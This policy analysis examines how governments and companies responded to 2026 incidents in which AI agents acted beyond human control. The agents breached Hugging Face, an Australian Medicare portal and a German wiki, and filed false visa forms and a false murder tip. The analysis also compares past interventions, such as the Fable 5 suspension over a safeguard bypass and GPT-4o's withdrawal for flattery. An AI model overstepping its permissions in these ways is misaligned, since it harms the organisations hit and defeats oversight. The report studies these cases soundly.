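Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluation and kill switches among the leading proposals but found no clear consensus on which would reach a final bill. Legislators also disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state ones. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to assess the causes of future AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. This is a procedural step, but it could help members tell serious incidents from trivial ones.

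If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, it will be hard to say how much the incidents contributed. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure includes both people who fear rogue agents and people who fear higher electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. In November, a separate scandal over Nvidia and chip exports to China added to the pressure for new AI rules.

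### The White House wants reports but no slowdown

Both before and after the incidents, President Trump opposed slowing AI development. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Blumenthal said companies could simply choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

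A Senate hearing on AI agents acting beyond human control covered the Hugging Face attack, among other subjects. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work, and several senators agreed. The senators did not agree on what to do next. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, called for new regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

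On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has until 1 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It will also review how federal agencies learn about AI breaches and failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). A few days earlier, Clayton had rejected a pause in AI development and said existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

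The task force's first case came from Anthropic's October disclosures. After the company reported the 20 visa applications and the false Philadelphia tip, the task force said that notifying the government and repairing any harm were mandatory, and that it would not tolerate late reports. It did not specify any penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for AI companies to report incidents, according to Hoefer.

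NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the day after that meeting. The agencies probably began writing this technical guidance before Anthropic's disclosure, which came only a week earlier, and NIST had discussed incident reporting at workshops earlier in the year. An engineer who wants to stop a run can cite the practices, but no agency can punish a developer for ignoring them.

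MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes a 17 October interview in which Clayton gave the visa case as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. In under three weeks, the administration had moved from a purely voluntary accord to considering a legal duty. Clayton's explanation suggests that Anthropic's disclosure contributed to this change. But he also said that the government wanted to be informed without "holding people back", so its greater interest in hearing about incidents may not have made it any readier to stop the systems that cause them.

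The FTC's inquiry is potentially more serious, because the agency can compel companies to hand over documents. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it, though it may have given the FTC more to ask about. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force, whose charter includes preventing overregulation.

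### The European Union asks for more

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. The AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on sale. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, which had nothing to do with rogue agents. The AI Office would probably have sent such requests in its first month of enforcement whatever had happened in July.

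OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. Officials judged these insufficient and used their formal powers to ask for more, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews and others called this an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson later said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies to begin in December 2026 or January 2027.

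On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies a second set of questions, this time specifically about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that companies had filed incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The officials wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

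Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission already had a reporting law, a dedicated office and the power to impose fines, so this is some of the best evidence that publicity gives regulators information beyond what they get from confidential reporting. Virkkunen partly excused the companies, saying they did not always know what their own agents were doing.

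Two OpenAI cases show how uncertain the reporting duty was in practice. Three days after outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from the company but would not say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission said that OpenAI had not filed a formal report in the other case, which involved RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

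The EU has legal powers to evaluate models itself, fine companies and remove models from the market. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers urged it to be ready to use all of its powers. The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers argue puts the testing of unreleased models outside the AI Office's authority. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Anthropic's three breaches and the attack on Hugging Face also took place before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the companies would presumably raise this in their defence.

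The Commission also faces a diplomatic obstacle. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and a formal case against two of the most prominent would add to that dispute. If the Commission delays or drops the proceedings, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the companies' replies or US pressure persuaded it.

### Australia proposes a reporting law

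In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It accessed three government websites in all. Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, a week before the company told the government about the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

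The Australian government commissioned a rapid review. In October, a parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, took evidence about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology to the committee and said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. On 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). It also wanted developers to track incidents in Australia and report them by clear deadlines (UA.News, *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*).

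On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. He did not publish its findings, so the public still could not see how the government thought the breach had happened. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) shows that the recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting, although news headlines announced it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review created no new duty and set no start date.

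The government promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties, and said officials would consider a new criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from breaking the law. Albanese expected that national standards would set out how companies must report incidents by the end of the year. The government had already planned to introduce legislation on data centres and frontier models by then, and parliament was expected to pass it in early 2027. The breach seems to have prompted the reporting rules and the proposed offence, but probably not the plan to legislate.

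Albanese described the breach as minor, but Australia's response was the strongest of any government's relative to the harm done. This may be because the victim was the government, the portal had the name of a health service that nearly every Australian uses, and OpenAI had sent its notice to a public email inbox. A breach of the same size at a private company might have produced only a few news stories.

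### American states and the United Kingdom

American states may take the next targeted steps before Congress acts. Virkkunen said in November that several states were already investigating the incidents. That month's elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments and the attorney general's office in five states, according to Lau and colleagues. An attorney general can open an inquiry without a new law.

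The UK government's AI Security Institute published evidence about unsanctioned actions in its own evaluation runs. This helped developers and researchers understand the problem but didn't impose restrictions on anyone.

### What disclosure changed

Disclosure clearly did not start the FTC inquiry or the drafting of the FRONTIER Act. It probably had little effect on the first European requests, and Australia's parliamentary committee had started work before anyone there knew about the Medicare breach. These four cases make up a fair share of the government actions that look like a wave of official reaction when listed by date.

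There is much stronger evidence that the incidents caused Australia's rapid review, the EU's November questions and the American task force's demand for immediate disclosure, because officials named the incidents as their reason in each case. It is less clear that officials needed public disclosure to act. OpenAI had told the Australian government about the breach, and Anthropic had notified the White House, so both governments could have done much the same after a confidential report. Clayton's public rebuke, however, would have made little sense if the public had known nothing about the case.

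Publicity probably mattered most to legislators. Few members of Congress would have seen a confidential report to an agency, and those who did could not have used it to win support for a bill. Lieu, Moran, Hawley and Murphy all built their arguments on events that voters could read about. Publicity probably mattered somewhat less to EU officials, who received some reports directly but learned of other incidents from newspapers.

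### Why no government ordered a stop

Clayton's instructions to Anthropic were the closest any government came to an order. He said the task force had told the company to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He did not mention any instruction to withdraw a model or suspend its tests, and the task force had not announced any penalty for refusing.

Governments may have held back for several reasons. OpenAI had already paused training twice and Anthropic had halted its outside cyber evaluations, so an order would have been partly redundant. The incidents had caused little publicly visible damage. In the United States, officials had no obvious legal basis for ordering a shutdown, which was Lieu's argument for his bill. But Clayton and Trump both opposed slowing development, so new powers would probably not have led to an order in 2026.

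The export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that a lack of legal authority was not always the main obstacle to government action. If the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act described the controls correctly, the Commerce Department used an existing law to restrict access to two leading models because of their capabilities, without waiting for them to cause harm. The same administration responded to actual incidents with statements and voluntary guidance. It may have been more willing to stop foreigners from using a powerful model than to stop an American company from building one.

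### Whether it paid to come forward

A developer deciding whether to report its next incident will look at how officials treated the firms that reported earlier ones.

| Case | How it became public | Official response to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Victim's announcement, then OpenAI's | Senate hearing, EU questions, EU proceedings planned |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Company's own announcement | EU questions, EU proceedings planned |
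| Anthropic: visa forms and false tip | Company's own report | Public rebuke, instructions to repair the harm |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | After late notice to the government | Parliamentary questions and a review, but no penalty expected |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Outside researchers | EU examined the company's report |
| Google: three companies | Newspaper inquiry | None reported |

Anthropic gained no obvious benefit from being open about its incidents. It found and announced its three breaches itself, yet it faces the same planned proceedings in Europe as OpenAI, whose victim had already made the attack public. Google waited until a newspaper asked before disclosing, and Virkkunen did not name it as a recipient of the November questions, although she said that other companies had also had incidents. Arnold and Llerena had feared that companies would be penalised for candour in this way.

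The comparison is weak, however, because Google's case came to light later, so officials had less time to respond, and they may have questioned the company in private. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed more incidents than Google did, and any regulator would start with the firms that seemed to have the most. The consequences of disclosure were modest in any case. By early December, no government had fined a developer over these incidents, and the Australian federal police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

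Officials complained about delay at least as much as about the incidents themselves. Australian politicians criticised OpenAI for taking months to tell them, and the American task force warned companies against late reports. A developer could conclude that it should report sooner. But if officials count the delay from the day of the incident, they will be hardest on the firms that search their old logs most thoroughly, because those searches turn up old incidents.

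Australia's plan could avoid this problem because it is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. The government has not said how long the reporting period will be or when it will start. If it starts on the day of the incident, a developer that discovers a breach three months later may already have missed the deadline and have little reason to report it.

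## Whether a contested intervention makes the next one harder

People can object to a decision to stop something as well as to the failure that prompted it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023, the public heard about the dismissal but not about any failure behind it. A manager or official who has watched such a dispute may hesitate longer before acting on the next warning. Nobody has measured this effect in AI. The closest measurements come from American police forces, whose officers decide many times a day whether to stop someone.

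### Police officers under investigation

The US Department of Justice can investigate a police department it suspects of a pattern of unlawful conduct, such as excessive force. Critics fear that officers respond by doing less police work ("de-policing"). Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer tested this in *Policing the Police* (2020) by comparing crime in investigated cities, before and after the investigation was announced, with crime in other cities.

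The results depended on whether the investigation followed a "viral" incident, in which a person's death at the hands of the police had drawn national attention. It did in Riverside, Cincinnati, Chicago, Baltimore and Ferguson, where homicides and total crime then rose sharply. Devi and Fryer estimated almost 900 extra homicides and 34,000 extra felonies across these cities in two years. After the other investigations, homicides and total crime fell on average.

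Devi and Fryer's main explanation is that officers in the five cities abruptly began intervening much less. In the month after the announcement, police contacts with civilians fell by almost 90 per cent in Chicago and by 54 per cent in Riverside. In St. Louis, next to Ferguson, the work that officers started on their own initiative fell by 46 per cent. If this is right, a review by an AI regulator would make managers less willing to act if it came during a national scandal, but the same review done quietly might not.

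However, five cities are a small sample, and Chicago's results are hard to interpret because three things happened there in less than six weeks. The city released a video of an officer killing a teenager, the federal government announced its investigation, and officers had to start completing a longer form for each street stop under an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In *What Caused the 2016 Chicago Homicide Spike*, Cassell and Fowles (2018) blame the fall in street stops for the rise in homicides from 480 in 2015 to 754 in 2016, but they attribute that fall to the ACLU agreement and call the result an "ACLU effect". The increase of 274 equals almost a third of Devi and Fryer's estimate for all five cities.

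Chicago's officers may also have changed their methods more than they reduced their policing. David Hausman and a colleague found that traffic stops became much more common in the neighbourhoods where street searches had fallen (*End of stop-and-frisk practice in Chicago led to increase in minority traffic stops*, 2023). They had no direct evidence that one change caused the other. But if Devi and Fryer's count left out traffic stops, the 90 per cent figure overstates how far officers withdrew.

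A killing that attracts national attention may also have effects even without an investigation. Premkumar (2020), in *Intensified Scrutiny and Bureaucratic Effort*, lists four: closer scrutiny of officers, less help from the public in finding suspects, fewer reports of crime, and changes in how many people offend. Another version of this work, *Public Scrutiny, Police Behavior, and Crime Consequences*, found that officers reduced their effort and crime rose after such killings. Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, likewise concluded that both police and civilians change their behaviour after a scandal. These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Devi and Fryer, who anticipated this objection by pointing to cities where a viral killing led to no investigation and crime did not rise in the same way.

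Studies of federal intervention in police departments in general have become more reassuring as their data have improved. *De-Policing*, by Rushin and Edwards, found that some crime rates rose in the first years after an intervention and that the effect then faded. A later article with the same title (Edwards and Rushin, 2025) used a much larger dataset and found no evidence of de-policing, and crime eventually fell relative to the comparison group. An average over dozens of departments could still hide a bad result in the few that had a scandal. The later study also inferred officers' behavior from crime rates and the share of crimes solved.

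In *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety*, Campbell (2025) used direct records of what officers did in Seattle, where the Justice Department opened an investigation in 2011 without much public outrage. The investigation led officers to cut the stops they made on their own initiative by 24 per cent. Serious crime did not detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2 to 3 per cent. The drop in stops partly contradicts Devi and Fryer, who found that investigations without a viral incident left the amount of policing unchanged.

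Officers mostly gave up the stops that mattered least. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55 per cent of stops before the investigation but over 90 per cent of the reduction. When the investigation ended, stops increased again, though not to their former level in minority neighbourhoods. Officers also wrote arrest reports that were 26 per cent longer, presumably to protect themselves. By contrast, the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed tried to minimise written reports of cyberattacks. An AI developer under scrutiny might, like the police, drop its least useful interventions and document the rest better. But a developer may face only one or two decisions a year about whether to pause a major training run, whereas a police officer makes many stops a month and can drop a few of them.

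### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their announcement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, and gave no examples. This was the strongest step the board could take to control the company, and many people assumed safety was the reason, but it was not a decisive intervention in the strict sense because no AI system stopped as a result.

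More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter objecting to Altman's dismissal and threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

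The board's reasons for dismissing Altman are still in dispute. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her charge was much more specific than the original announcement, but she made it six months after the staff signed their letter, too late to influence their decision.

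In 2024, OpenAI's new board set up a safety committee, which later gained the power to delay model releases. OpenAI presented its 2026 training pauses as company decisions, so they do not show whether the committee has become willing to overrule the chief executive. The comparison is also weak because nearly all the directors had changed, and those who lost the earlier dispute were no longer there to make the next decision.

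### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users from ChatGPT. The Garante's stated reasons were that a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and that nothing prevented young children from using the service.

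Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers on GitHub produced about 50 per cent less in the first two working days of the block. Their output then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around such blocks.

In April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI met enough of them to restore ChatGPT on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a question about users' age. The authority did not concede that the order had been wrong. It continued its investigation and in December 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

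The next case began within weeks, on 28 January 2025, when the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The authority had the same four members as in 2023, and two years of argument over ChatGPT had evidently not made them less willing to intervene.

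DeepSeek was an easier target than OpenAI, though. OpenAI had cooperated, and many Italians relied on ChatGPT by March 2023. DeepSeek rejected the Garante's jurisdiction, and its app had become popular only days before the order. The order also drew much less protest in Italy. A second order against a service that millions of Italians used every day would better test the Garante's willingness to intervene.

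### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

Hardly anyone objected when OpenAI first withdrew a version of GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company removed an update within days because it made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily, and it published a detailed account of what had gone wrong. Users got the previous version back, so they lost nothing they valued.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. OpenAI wanted to spare people from choosing from a list of models, since GPT-5 would automatically adjust its effort to each question. This was a product decision, not a safety intervention, but it showed what can happen when a developer withdraws a model that people have grown attached to. Some users described losing a friend, and others complained that the change had broken their working routines. The next day, OpenAI's chief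 executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying subscribers could have the model back, and OpenAI restored it within a week. He later called the sudden withdrawal a mistake.

OpenAI remained willing to upset these users. In September 2025 it began moving emotionally sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to models it considered safer, and it kept doing so when subscribers complained. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

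This time OpenAI gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that probably still meant hundreds of thousands of people. Since August, newer models had given users more control over ChatGPT's tone. Keeping GPT-4o had also become riskier, because families had sued OpenAI over the deaths of people who had confided in it. OpenAI seems to have responded to the August backlash by preparing the withdrawal better rather than giving up on it.

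### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report from am.ee, explains that it is a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse in hacking, biology and chemistry. Three days after the release, both models went offline for all customers worldwide. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US government had forced the company to disable them over a disputed way around the safeguards.

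According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The directive did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly establish each customer's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality. Anthropic's statement does not name the department responsible, but the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act later identified it as the Commerce Department.

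The government's reasons are less certain, because the letter cited national security without details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. No AI agent had acted on its own and there was no known harm, so this was an "issue" rather than an incident in Wei and Heim's terms.

Anthropic, the main objector, wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, which had revealed a few minor, known software flaws. It said that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick, and that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that new releases would nearly stop across the industry if every developer had to withdraw a model over a finding like this.

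These claims come from a company that was losing business, and the government published no evidence to check them against. Anthropic also said that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant and that someone will probably find a broad method in future. Officials could have argued that this justified acting on an early sign, but they did not make that argument in public, so nobody could judge whether it was their reason.

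The suspension lasted about 18 days. The government may have got a change it wanted, so the end of the suspension, like the end of Italy's block, does not show that the intervention was mistaken. The order also upset an ally. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said it had affected customers in the United Kingdom and connected it with Britain's need for its own technology.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later, the same administration did not order a halt. The June dispute may have made officials more careful, but the administration's opposition to any slowdown could explain equally well why they held back. Export controls also govern what foreigners can obtain, so they suited a product sold worldwide better than a test inside an American company. Officials may also have treated the two events as unrelated.

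### Reasons, authority and the power to punish

The four selected cases cannot establish a general effect. They are well known because people fought over them, so they leave out interventions that people accepted quietly. Only the Italian and Fable 5 cases were decisive interventions against an AI system on grounds of public protection. At most, the four cases can count against an explanation that fits them badly.

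| Case | Reasons published at the time | Legal authority | Could those who bore the cost punish the body? | What the body did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board, 2023 | One general sentence | Clear | Yes, staff could leave together | New directors created a safety committee |
| Garante and ChatGPT, 2023 | Detailed order | Clear for OpenAI, disputed by DeepSeek | Hardly | Fined OpenAI and blocked DeepSeek |
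| OpenAI and GPT-4o, August 2025 | A simpler product | Clear | Yes, subscribers could cancel | Retired the model with notice |
| US government and Fable 5, 2026 | National security, no details | Existing export law, in a new use | To some extent | Ordered no stop over later incidents |

Clear legal authority did the least to protect a decision. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but he was reinstated within five days. OpenAI also owned GPT-4o outright, yet it reversed its decision to withdraw the model even faster. Legal authority matters when objectors can go to court, but these employees and subscribers could apply pressure without suing. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic complied with the government's order at once. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not follow a transparent process set out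 in law. Clearer authority might therefore have reduced the company's opposition without much affecting whether it complied.

Whether the intervener published its reasons fits the pattern better. The Garante explained itself most fully and went on to act again, while the board and the US government explained little. Because the Garante had stated its complaints, it could turn each one into a condition and lift the block when OpenAI complied. The board had given its critics nothing specific to answer or correct, so it could only insist on the dismissal or give in. GPT-4o fits the pattern less well. OpenAI explained its plan in August 2025, but subscribers rejected the explanation because they did not want a simpler product. An explanation is unlikely to help much if the people made worse off by the decision think the reason is poor.

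Objectors' power to punish the developer or regulator explains the first three cases with the fewest exceptions. OpenAI's employees could all have quit within a week, whereas Italian users could do almost nothing to the Garante, whose members parliament elects for seven years. GPT-4o gives the closest comparison, because the company, the model and the objectors were the same both times. By 2026 far fewer people used the model, so OpenAI had less to lose if they left, and it did not back down. But by then it also had better reasons, gave notice and faced lawsuits, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the subscribers' weaker position.

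The Fable 5 case fits this explanation less well. Anthropic and its customers had nothing like the leverage over the government that OpenAI's staff had over its board, yet the government did not repeat the order. The dispute may have hurt officials in ways outsiders could not see, for example by bringing pressure from allies or from other American companies that sell models abroad. Or officials may have been as willing to intervene as before but seen no suitable case.

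The reasons given for an intervention and the punishment that follows it also affect each other. If OpenAI's board had published Toner's account on 17 November 2023, some of the 700 employees might not have signed the letter, and those who did would have had less power over the company. They might equally have signed anyway, because a share sale was approaching and Microsoft was offering jobs. The asymmetry of blame also worked against the board, as it does against a manager who orders a pause. It hurt the Garante less because users' payment details had already leaked when it acted.
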